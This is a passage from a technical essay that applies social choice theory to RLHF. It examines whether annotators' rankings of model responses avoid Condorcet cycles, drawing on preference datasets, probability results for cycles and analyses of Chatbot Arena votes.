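The shares for HelpSteer2 add up to 162%, so many disagreements also had more than one cause. But any preferences over just two responses fit on one axis. Data on pairs can therefore show which axes exist, but not whether one axis is enough for three or more responses.

### Annotators who differ in only one way

Responses can differ in many respects without causing a cycle, provided that the annotators differ from one another in only one. Suppose that each annotator scores a response x as

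q(x) + t · l(x),

where q(x) is a measure of quality that everyone shares, l(x) is the response's length, and t is how much this annotator likes length (negative for someone who prefers short responses). The annotator prefers a to b when

q(a) − q(b) + t · (l(a) − l(b)) > 0.

The left-hand side is linear in t, so it changes sign at most once as t increases. If we order the annotators by t, support therefore switches between a and b at most once. This makes the preferences single-crossing, so an odd number of annotators will have a consistent majority ranking. This remains true even if q(x) combines twenty qualities, as long as everyone combines them in the same way. A cycle is possible only if annotators disagree about the importance of at least two things.

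Some evidence suggests that people share a large part of their standards. The 1,500 participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) rated the importance of various attributes from 0 to 100 before they saw any responses. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. However, these ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing particular responses.

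### Accuracy, tone and brevity

Majority preferences can form a cycle over just three responses to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Response a is two exact sentences in textbook language. Response b is a warm, page-long explanation with one small mistake. Response c is a single cheerful sentence that is mostly wrong. From best to worst, the responses rank abc on accuracy, bca on tone and cab on brevity. If three annotators each put a different quality first, majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, even though each annotator consistently applies a sensible standard.

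The annotators do not each have to care about only one quality. A response could get two points for coming first on a quality, one for second and none for third.

| Response | Accuracy | Tone | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose an annotator gives accuracy a weight of w and the other two qualities a weight of 1 each. Response a then scores 2w + 1, b scores w + 2 and c scores 3. If w is even slightly above 1, the annotator's ranking is abc. Giving slightly more weight to tone instead produces bca, and giving slightly more to brevity produces cab. Three people who almost agree about what matters can therefore produce a cycle in which every majority is two to one.

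Like any Condorcet cycle, this one disappears if most annotators share a ranking. It also requires responses whose strengths conflict in the right pattern. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of responses, only 10.2% of pairs showed any conflict, meaning that annotators preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another. The figure is low partly because annotators called a tie in 94.6% of judgements about safety and 72.4% of those about truthfulness. Conflicts should be more common in sets of three or four responses, which contain three or six pairs.

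Annotators don't all weigh qualities the same way. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that seven people comparing stories often disagreed because they had different priorities, such as a clear narrative or emotional immediacy. Seven people are too few to show how common each set of priorities is.

### When the model writes the candidates

In RLHF, the candidates are responses written by a language model, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the set of possible responses as effectively unbounded. This makes Plott's and McKelvey's results about two dimensions more worrying for RLHF than for elections. A model can write at any length and with any degree of caution, so it comes much closer than an election does to offering every point in the plane.

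In practice, though, a model's responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 models and checked which values they expressed, using two scales from research on global values (traditional to secular, and security to self-expression). On average, only 15% of sets contained a response with traditional values. If none of the four responses mentions faith, religious and secular annotators have no chance to disagree about it, and their preferences may seem one-dimensional only because of the sampling.

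Asking a model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised that figure from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of sampling because it lets developers learn what more people want. This sampling may also make cycles more likely, since it brings more kinds of disagreement into each set of responses.

Halpern and colleagues point out that sets of generated responses often contain near-duplicates, which can break single-peakedness, though mostly harmlessly. Suppose x and x′ are the same answer in slightly different words, and y is a different answer. Some annotators prefer y to both versions, others prefer both versions to y, and each annotator orders x and x′ by some trivial detail. Each of the three responses may then be somebody's last choice, in which case no arrangement of them on a line makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. But if nobody places y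 between the two versions, the preferences are group-separable, and majority voting by an odd number of annotators remains consistent.

### What the datasets record

Testing single-peakedness requires several people who have each ranked the same three or more responses. PRISM lacks such data because only one person rated each set of responses. Its participants, who came from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four responses from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Sorting these scores gives that participant's ranking. Even when seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked whether God exists, each rated their own set of responses.

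PRISM also leaves out much of the variation in length, the most obvious axis. Kirk and colleagues told the models to write no more than 50 words so that length would not influence the scores. They found that no model was the favourite of most participants. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among four. A Condorcet winner can have few first choices, as the 200-word response did, so this result is not a sign of cycles.

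Zhang, Milli and their colleagues created Community Alignment, which has shared responses but no full rankings. The project began with a survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, and each participant saw 20. Each prompt came with four responses: two from opposite ends of a value scale, a balanced one and a model's default answer. The researchers considered four scales, and the two described above accounted for 70% of the response sets.

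These sets have an axis by design, with the balanced response in the middle, but the survey asked people only for their favourite. Any collection of favourites is compatible with single-peakedness, because any point on a line can be someone's peak. Asking people which response they liked least would have tested this, because nobody should put the balanced one last if preferences over the three designed responses are single-peaked on the intended axis.

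Most participants' average scores were near the middle of the scales, but these averages don't show whether preferences line up on one axis either. Someone who chose the traditional response half the time and the secular one half the time would have the same average as someone who always chose the balanced response.

The public dataset that followed contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, and at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. But they too chose only their favourite of four responses, so the order of the other three is unknown, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes.

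Two newer datasets come close to having the same people rank the same responses. For *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants returned two years later and ranked four models after talking to all of them, but again each person used their own prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings of each of many responses to open-ended prompts. These ratings form a preference profile only if the same people rated every response to a prompt, and the 1-to-5 scale makes ties likely.

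| Dataset | Several people judge the same responses | Each person orders three or more |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | No | Yes |
| PRISM-X | No | Yes, but as whole conversations |
| Community Alignment | Yes, ten or more for some prompts | No, favourite only |
| MultiPref and HelpSteer2 | Yes, three to five | No, pairs only |
| Artificial Hivemind | Yes, 25 ratings per response | Only if the raters are the same |

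No published study appears to have tested whether annotators' rankings of responses are single-peaked.

Such a test would also need to allow for people who contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* lists 44 cases in PRISM in which someone rated the same response to the same prompt twice and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time, or 58.6% of the time when they had first called it "slightly better". With this much noise, some rankings will not fit a line even if everyone's underlying preferences do. A useful test would ask annotators to rank the responses twice and then measure how many of them fit the best line. It should also use more than three responses, because with three, at least two-thirds of annotators always fit.

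### How many dimensions does the disagreement have?

Researchers can look for structure without full rankings by fitting a model to each person's choices. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) did this for PRISM and Community Alignment in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They used a reward model to represent each response as a list of 4,096 numbers, then scored the response by a weighted sum of those numbers. Each annotator's weights were the sum of a part shared by everyone and a personal part. If people differ in stable ways, such as always preferring shorter or more cautious responses, the personal part should help predict choices that were not used to fit the model.

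Adding the personal part did not improve predictions. For 200 Community Alignment annotators, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the shared weights predicted about 67% of new choices, and adding the personal part changed this by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was the same for annotators with the most data, and the personal part had no reliable benefit on PRISM either. An earlier method, LoRe, had higher reported accuracy, but its developers told Eldagla and colleagues that a preprocessing bug had affected those figures.

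A method that finds nothing may be too weak, so the researchers tested this one on artificial annotators whose tastes they had designed. An annotator's own weights predicted their choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another annotator's weights did. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy on new choices rose from 54% to 83%. The method can detect strong personal tastes, though it might miss weak tastes or those this reward model does not represent.

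Kirk, Liu and their colleagues reached a similar result by asking people directly. They trained one model on PRISM judgements pooled from everyone and another that adapted to each participant. Participants preferred both to a generic model, but the personalised model had only a marginal advantage over the pooled one.

The same thing happens with political choices. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) is mainly about how well language models imitate survey participants, but it also models real people's choices between policy proposals by placing each person and each proposal on a two-dimensional map. In Chile, where 1,991 adults made 20 choices each, the map predicted 66.2% of held-out choices. A single popularity ranking for everyone did slightly better, at 67.9%. The map still captured some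 political differences, since adding people's positions to demographic data raised the accuracy of guessing whether they were on the left or the right from 51.6% to 67.4%. But the researchers chose two dimensions in advance, so the study doesn't show how many dimensions people's preferences have.

Other counts of dimensions also depend on how researchers set up the measurement. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) used 50 directions of preference, a number the researchers chose. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, counted how many independent directions account for 95% of the variation in human scores of answers in Indian languages. The count was four when people scored four qualities and three when they scored three. People thus treated the qualities as distinct, but the count could not have exceeded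 the number of qualities they scored. The study's separate measure of disagreement between raters could not exceed three, because each answer had three raters.

Matters of taste and ambiguous prompts explained most disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. This is evidence against reading the weak personal effects as a sign that annotators share a single ranking and differ only by chance. If they did, large groups would rarely produce cycles. People's tastes may instead change with the prompt. Someone may want a short answer about necklaces and a long one about hot pots, and no fixed set of personal weights would predict both. The studies therefore count against stable personal axes that apply to all prompts, but they did not test whether each prompt has its own axis, which is all majority voting needs to avoid cycles.

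### A direct test with metrics as voters

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) tested domain restrictions directly, but with benchmark metrics, such as accuracy and speed, as the voters instead of people, and language models as the candidates. It used published results for 22 models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. For each subject, each metric ranks the models from best to worst, and these rankings together form a profile.

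The researchers checked for single-peakedness, group-separability and a condition they call distance-restrictedness. The strictest form of distance-restrictedness allows any two voters to disagree about the order of at most one pair of candidates. This prevents cycles because any two of Condorcet's three rankings disagree about two pairs.

They tried each of 83 sets of models with each of 42 sets of metrics, for 3,486 combinations. Preferences were single-peaked in all 57 subjects for 40.9% of the combinations, group-separable for 34.7% and distance-restricted for 13.2%. At least one of the three conditions held in all 57 subjects for 46.5%. The choice of metrics made a large difference, as the results for sets of three metrics show.

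| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The first row is unsurprising, because the accuracy metrics differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they tolerate. In the second row, two almost identical voters usually outvote the third. The last row is the most relevant to people with different priorities, because its metrics are accuracy, running time and output length. Fewer than half of its profiles were single-peaked, but about four in five had a consistent majority.

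Gordienko and colleagues also searched triples of metrics for cycles and found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, the order from best to worst was GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 by accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 by speed; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 by shortness of output. These real measurements form the same pattern as the three answers about the sky. But because the search covered many combinations, finding cycles in 51 subjects does not show that cycles are common. Across all 198,702 profiles in the main test, the majority ranking was consistent 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

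On OpenML, another collection of benchmark results, only 4 of 80 datasets met any of the three conditions, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking. In another 21, the full ranking was inconsistent, but one model still beat all the others.

These percentages do not apply to annotators. Each profile had three to six voters, and each voter cared about only one thing, whereas annotators in a large group will give many different weights to accuracy, tone and brevity. Still, the results show that ordinary measurements can produce a cycle like the one in the sky example.

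### Could discussion create an axis?

People who do not share an axis might find one by talking to each other. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this in 2013 with data from deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens reads briefing material, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts. They compared participants' rankings of policies before and after the discussions, and found that a larger share of the rankings fitted a single line afterwards, even though people did not generally come to agree on the policies. The increase was greater for issues that had received less public attention, and for participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively.

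Annotators usually work alone, and Kirk, Whitefield and their colleagues acknowledge that groups might reach different results from people questioned one at a time. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) use a lottery, as citizens' assemblies do, to select 145 PRISM participants who match the US population on seven characteristics, and train a model on their judgements. But these people had already given their ratings separately, so the study cannot show whether discussion would have changed them.

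A deliberative poll typically spends a weekend on a few issues, which would be too slow for a training dataset with thousands of prompts, each of which may have its own axis. Annotators could instead discuss a type of prompt, such as requests for medical advice, and then judge individual responses alone. If the pattern from deliberative polls carried over, discussion would work better for topics people have thought little about, such as the right length for a recipe, than for abortion.

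Discussion could produce a majority ranking without lining up everyone's preferences perfectly on one axis. Suppose that, after discussion, the annotator who values brevity accepts only that a mostly wrong answer about the sky cannot be the best one, and changes their ranking from cab to acb. The three rankings would then be abc, bca and acb. Each response is still somebody's last choice, so no line fits all three rankings, but nobody now ranks c first, and the majority ranking is abc.

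A developer could get the same effect at much lower cost with written guidelines, such as a rule that annotators never choose an inaccurate response over an accurate one. But the developer would then be settling part of the disagreement for the annotators, who would settle it themselves in a discussion.

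## How likely are cycles if nothing restricts the preferences?

Nobody has shown that annotators' preferences over responses have a structure that rules out cycles. Without such a structure, the chance of a cycle depends on how common each ranking is, and theorists have mostly calculated it for random rankings. Under the simplest assumption, called impartial culture, annotators choose their rankings independently and every ranking is equally likely.

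Three annotators can rank three responses in 6³ = 216 ways. A cycle requires either Condorcet's rankings (abc, bca and cab) or the three that cycle in the opposite direction (acb, cba and bac). Each set can be assigned to the three annotators in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles (5.6%) contain a cycle.

More annotators make a cycle slightly more likely. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2016), in *The Probability of a Condorcet Paradox Occuring tends to 0.087739828045910*, give the limit for a large odd number of annotators, about 8.8%. One might have expected 25%, since three majorities can come out in eight ways and two of the eight are cycles. But anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c, so each person's ranking works against a cycle. In one of their proofs, Liu and colleagues calculate the size of this effect. One person's votes on any two links of the cycle have a correlation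 of −1/3. In a large group the margins approximately follow a bell curve with the same correlations, and the chance that all three point the same way round is

1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

Under the impartial culture, adding a fourth response to three exactly doubles the chance that there is no Condorcet winner. If there are no ties, the majorities over four responses contain no cycles of three when there is both a winner and a loser (a response that loses to all the others), one when there is only a winner or only a loser, and two when there is neither. Reversing every ranking leaves the probabilities unchanged, so having only a winner is as likely as having only a loser. The average number of cycles is therefore twice the chance of having no winner. It is also four times the chance that a given triple forms a cycle, because four responses contain four triples, so the chance of having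 no winner among four responses is twice the chance of a cycle among three.

| Annotators | No Condorcet winner among three responses | No Condorcet winner among four |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 13.9% |
| Very many | 8.8% | 17.5% |

### Many responses and a small panel

Under the impartial culture, an excellent response and a nonsensical one are equally likely to come first. The Luce model allows these chances to differ by giving each response a positive weight λ. An annotator chooses a first-place response with probability proportional to its weight, then chooses second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If a, b and c have weights 3, 2 and 1, the ranking abc has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, and cba has probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15. If all the weights are equal, the model is the same as the impartial culture.

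Liu and colleagues prove two results about a panel of m annotators who each rank all n responses. They assume that there are at least three annotators, that each draws a strict ranking independently from the same Luce model, and that the weights stay between two fixed positive numbers, A and B, however many responses there are. The first result is that the probability of at least one Condorcet cycle is at least

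1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Cycles therefore become almost certain as responses are added. Under the impartial culture the same constants work for every panel size, but with unequal weights they depend on m, A and B.

The proof divides the responses into separate triples (the first three, the next three, and so on). Under the Luce model, an annotator's orderings of these triples are independent. With three annotators and equal weights, each triple avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, so the chance that all of them do is (17/18)^(n/3) when n is a multiple of three. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least about 44% for 30 responses and 99.7% for 300. These figures are underestimates because they ignore every triple that includes responses from different groups. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so they have an average of 120/18, or about 6.7, cycles of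 three.

The second result is about Condorcet winners, which can exist even when there are cycles lower down. Up to logarithmic factors, the probability that the panel has a Condorcet winner falls in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. This is 1/√n for three annotators, n^(−2/3) for five and 1/n for any even number. (When no Condorcet winner exists and there are no ties, Nash learning from human feedback leads to a mix of responses.)

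Part of this was already known for the impartial culture. In 1968 Mark Garman and Morton Kamien conjectured that the chance of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as options are added. Robert May proved this in 1971 and found the exact rate for three voters. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) gives the rate for every odd number of voters. With three voters and n responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner is about 2.78/√n, or 28% for 100 responses and 9% for 1,000.

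Sauermann's proof starts by giving each response a random number between 0 and 1 for each annotator, who ranks the responses from the smallest number to the largest. With three annotators, suppose a response has the numbers x, y and z. The first annotator prefers a given rival to it with probability x, the second with probability y and the third with probability z. If these numbers are small, the rival wins a majority with probability of about xy + xz + yz. To beat all n − 1 rivals, the response needs this sum to be around 1/n or less, which typically happens when x, y and z are all below about 1/√n. Among 100 responses, this means the winner usually has to be in about the top tenth of all three annotators' rankings. All three numbers are this small with probability n^(−3/2), and any of the n responses could win, so the chance of a winner is roughly n · n^(−3/2) = 1/√n. With m annotators,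 a rival needs ⌈m/2⌉ supporters to stop a response from winning, and the same calculation gives the general formula.

With unequal weights the rivals are no longer interchangeable, so Liu and colleagues use a counting argument instead. For each annotator, they list the responses ranked above a given one. If the longest ⌈m/2⌉ lists have a member in common, at least half the panel prefers that member, and the given response is not a Condorcet winner. Long lists almost always have a member in common. The lists are short enough to avoid this only if the whole panel ranks the response unusually high, and weights between fixed bounds don't change how fast that becomes unlikely. The result still holds if one annotator in five ignores the model and ranks the responses arbitrarily.

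### The population behind the panel

A reward model can capture every majority preference in the population from which Liu and colleagues draw their annotators, although they conclude that reward-based methods such as RLHF cannot fully capture human preferences.

Consider two responses, i and j, and an annotator filling in a ranking under the Luce model. Draws of other responses don't affect which of the two comes first. When a draw does pick one of them, the odds are λᵢ to λⱼ, whatever else remains. The share of the population that prefers i to j is therefore

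λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ).

This exceeds one half exactly when λᵢ is larger than λⱼ, so the population's majorities follow the order of the weights and can't form a cycle. If we also set each response's score to the logarithm of its weight, the expression becomes the Bradley–Terry formula. The impossibility theorem thus concerns people whose preferences, taken together, fit the standard assumption of RLHF exactly. (A footnote in the paper warns against confusing its model with the Plackett–Luce model, a well-known extension of Bradley–Terry, but the two have the same formula.)

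The cycles arise because the panel is small. Suppose one response has a weight of 10 and 100 rivals have a weight of 1 each. Ten in eleven people prefer the favourite to any given rival. In a panel of three, a given rival wins a majority 2.3% of the time, so the favourite loses to two or three of the hundred on average. In a panel of 101, the chance that it loses to even one of them is less than one in a billion billion.

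The same thing happens to cycles if the set of responses is fixed and all the weights are different. Suppose the population's narrowest majority is 1/2 + δ. By a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding, a panel of m annotators fails to reproduce a given majority with probability of at most e^(−2mδ²). There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the chance that the panel gets any of them wrong is at most

n(n−1)/2 · e^(−2mδ²),

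which shrinks to zero as the panel grows. For ten responses and a narrowest majority of 60%, a panel of 425 has less than a 1% chance of containing a cycle.

The theorem's guarantee also weakens as the number of annotators grows. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, the bound in the proof guarantees an even chance of a cycle only once there are about 29,000 responses with three annotators, or 17 million with five. The true numbers are surely much smaller, but developers who worry about cycles among a few responses can make them less likely by asking more people.

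Extra annotators don't help if the weights are equal, because the population is then evenly split on every pair. Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, proves that under the impartial culture the chance of a Condorcet winner still tends to zero as the numbers of voters and candidates grow, even if the number of voters grows much faster than the fourth power of the number of candidates. But a reward model can represent such a population by giving every response the same score.

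Near-ties lie between these cases, and a language model that produces many similar responses will create many of them. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) considers electorates in which every pairwise contest is close. The bell curve of vote margins is almost flat near zero, so the eight possible patterns of majorities among three options become about equally likely. Two of the eight are cycles, so the chance of a cycle rises to about 25%. These cycles are fairly harmless, because about half the voters are content with the outcome of each contest.

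### Whose preferences should the reward model represent?

The theorem shows that when a few people rank many responses, scores will rarely match all of their majority preferences. Whether this is a problem depends on whether anyone else's preferences matter. Sauermann's example is a group of friends choosing a holiday rental from a long list. The friends are the whole electorate, so if their majorities form a cycle, there is no larger group whose preferences could settle the choice. Annotators, however, usually represent a much larger population of users. If that population follows the Luce model, cycles in the annotators' majorities are noise, and a reward model should ignore them.

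This objection doesn't show that reward models can represent human preferences, because the Luce model assumes a population without cycles. If the population is instead divided equally among the rankings abc, bca and cab, a random panel of three has no Condorcet winner 22% of the time, a panel of five 37% of the time, and a panel of 101 more than 99.9% of the time. Asking more people makes the cycle clearer in this population, so a researcher who finds cycles in a small panel could learn a lot by enlarging it.

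Sauermann proves that Condorcet winners are rarest when everyone in the population holds some rotation of the same ranking and all rotations are equally common. An earlier claim was that they are rarest under the impartial culture. Ilia Tsetlin and colleagues had shown that this is true for three options if the population's own majorities don't cycle. So if odd-sized panels of independently chosen annotators ranked three responses to each of many prompts and had no Condorcet winner more than 8.8% of the time, the population's own majorities would have to cycle on some of those prompts.

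If every way of dividing a population among the six rankings of three responses were equally likely, there would be a cycle about 6% of the time, according to a simulation by Liu and colleagues. A formula that Lackner and Lackner quote gives exactly 1/16 in the limit of a large electorate, so a larger panel would not remove these cycles. But these figures depend on the assumption that all divisions are equally likely, and there is no particular reason to believe that about responses.

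### Elections and internet polls

Real electorates have Condorcet winners far more often than they would if voters ranked candidates at random. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted these winners in four collections of ranked ballots while testing a new voting rule.

| Ballots | Contests | Average options | Average voters | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 9 (polls with a winner) | 33 (polls with a winner) | 73.62% |
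| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.69% |
| US elections | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.63% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |

Under the impartial culture, where each voter's ranking is drawn uniformly at random, a large electorate with seven candidates would have a Condorcet winner 63% of the time. There was a Condorcet winner in all but 14 of 1,070 Scottish elections, so those voters' preferences are evidently far from random.

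The two American exceptions were close elections. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election with roughly 10,000 voters, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. If eight voters had switched from preferring Worlobah to preferring Arab, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, the smallest margin in the cycle was 46 votes.

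The internet polls look more like annotation, with several options and a few dozen voters, and more than a quarter of them had no Condorcet winner. Not all of these had cycles, because Todd and Volić require a winner to beat every other option outright, and ties are common in small groups. If ten people choose between two options at random, they split evenly about a quarter of the time. The polls also vary widely in size, so the overall percentage is weak evidence about any particular number of voters and options.

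Public elections may be a poor guide to responses for other reasons too. Seven candidates form only 35 triples, whereas 100 responses form 161,700, and a language model can always write more responses. Candidates also tend to come from parties whose positions voters know, which gives many voters a shared left–right axis. The responses to a prompt may have no such axis, and only a few people may compare them.

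Legislatures are closer to RLHF in that their members can write new options. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) lists several reported legislative cycles, including one among amendments to a 1953 agricultural bill in the US House of Representatives and others in the Swedish and Norwegian parliaments. Researchers picked these cases because they were unusual, so the cases show that such cycles happen but not how often.

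Other differences make cycles less likely for responses than for candidates. Some responses are wrong or off topic, and almost everyone will rank them low. Sauermann similarly argues that groups of friends usually manage to book a holiday rental because some rentals are better than others. Cycles are also less likely when people compare fewer responses. With four responses per prompt, an odd-sized panel has a Condorcet winner at least 82% of the time, even under the impartial culture. With a thousand responses and three annotators, it would have one only about 9% of the time.

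## Do human votes on chatbots and their responses contain cycles?

Chatbot Arena, a website now called LMArena, has collected well over a million human votes on language models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads responses from two models side by side and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the site picks the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. Researchers usually add up the results for each pair of models, so the candidates are models rather than single responses.

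When researchers call such votes intransitive, they may mean that the majorities form a cycle, or only that the votes don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Votes can fit that model poorly even if every majority is consistent with a single ranking.

### Votes that fit a ranking but no set of scores

Suppose that people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 88% of the time and A to C 60% of the time. All three majorities agree with the ranking ABC. But under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add up along a chain. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, so they should be 2.4 for A over C. That would mean A beats C 92% of the time instead of 60%.

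This example comes from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), where it doesn't involve conflicting values. A is the best and C the worst, but people easily notice why B is better than C and often miss why A is better than C. Votes can split almost evenly because the candidates are about equally good or because the difference is hard to see, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small gap in quality.

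Xing uses a Hodge decomposition to measure how far votes are from fitting any set of scores. It splits the log-odds into a score part, which some set of scores reproduces exactly, and a cyclic part, which no scores can reproduce. With three candidates and equal weight on each pair, each link's cyclic part is a third of the sum of the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, and the rest is its score part. Here the sum is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so each link's cyclic part is 2.0/3, or about 0.67.

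| Comparison | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.40 | −0.27 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| C over A | −0.40 | −1.07 | 0.67 |

The score part and the best Bradley–Terry fit both rank B above A, although 60% of people prefer A to B. The squares of the score and cyclic parts add up to the squares of the original log-odds, so the cyclic part can be expressed as a share of the total, which is 31% in this example.

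The cyclic share is a poor guide to whether there is a majority cycle. With three equally weighted candidates, a majority cycle always gives a share above one-third, but votes without a cycle can have a share of up to two-thirds. With many candidates, there can be a cycle even when the share is tiny, because a few narrow majorities among middling candidates count for very little compared with the lopsided contests between good candidates and bad ones.

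### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

There are several degrees of consistency between having a majority ranking and fitting the Bradley–Terry model. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) defines three. Each applies whenever A gets at least half the votes against B, and B gets at least half against C.

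| Stochastic transitivity | What A must get against C | In Xing's example, where A gets 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least 50% | Holds |
| Moderate | At least the smaller of the other two shares (60%) | Holds |
| Strong | At least the larger of the other two shares (88%) | Fails |

Strong transitivity implies moderate transitivity, which implies weak transitivity. The Bradley–Terry model implies all three, but strong transitivity does not imply the Bradley–Terry model. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60% of the votes, strong transitivity holds, but under the Bradley–Terry model A would have to get 69% against C.

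Weak transitivity is the condition that matters for Arrow's theorem, because it holds exactly when the majorities fit one ranking, with ties allowed. If it fails, there is either a majority cycle or a loop that includes ties, like the one the rankings cab and bca produce. A failure of moderate or strong transitivity alone is not evidence of a cycle.

### Do scores fit the Arena votes?

Xing looked for a cyclic part in a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which were 31% of the votes, then kept only the pairs of models with at least 100 votes and, from those, the largest connected group of models. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic part was 4.2% of the total, with each pair weighted by its number of votes.

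Chance alone would produce some cyclic part, because win rates based on a few hundred votes are never exact. To find out how much, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, simulated 2,000 new sets of votes from the scores, and measured the cyclic part of each set. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% and was below 3.5% in 95% of the sets. A share of 4.2% or more would be rare if the Bradley–Terry model were true (p = 0.008).

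The violation is small, however. The best-fitting scores lose only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and a rough correction for noise reduces this to 0.0013. No loop of three models stood out more than expected, given how many were checked. The result also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06, and including pairs with fewer votes raised it further.

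In a larger set of 1.8 million votes on 129 models, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a particular place where scores fail. They allowed the log-odds to be steeper for some kinds of pair than for others:

log-odds of i over j = k · (score of i − score of j).

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for related ones. The estimate was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, while their results against other models implied it would win 60.3%.

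A likely reason is that near-copies share most of their strengths and quirks, so people judge them on the few details in which they differ. Bakshi and colleagues note that this is hard to square with limited attention, which should make votes between near-copies closer to even. (Visitors did call more ties between versions, 44% against 35% for unrelated models, but the multipliers come from the votes that weren't ties.)

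These multipliers cannot produce a cycle, because multiplying a gap by a positive number never changes which model is ahead, so the majorities still follow the scores. They can break strong transitivity. For example, if a new version leads an old version by 1 point, and the old version leads an unrelated model by 0.1, the log-odds are 1.37 between the versions but only 1.1 between the new version and the unrelated model. The multipliers cannot break moderate transitivity, because the gap between the top and bottom models is always at least twice the smaller of the two gaps that make it up.

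Bakshi and colleagues also tried more flexible models, including one that can represent cycles because it describes each language model by several numbers instead of a single score. On new votes, none of these reduced the prediction error by more than about 0.02%, and they did worse than single scores on unseen pairs of language models. If large cycles were common among language models, the flexible models should have predicted clearly better. The test is much less informative about narrow cycles, because predicting 50% for a contest whose true rate is 51% also raises the error by only about 0.02%.

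### The cycles that researchers have named

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) looks directly at which models beat which, instead of fitting scores, in seven sets of votes on models that write text, search the web, interpret images, or generate images or video.

| Condition | Datasets that meet it |
|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | 7 of 7 |
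| Weak transitivity | 3 of 7 |
| Moderate transitivity | 1 of 7 |
| Strong transitivity | 0 of 7 |

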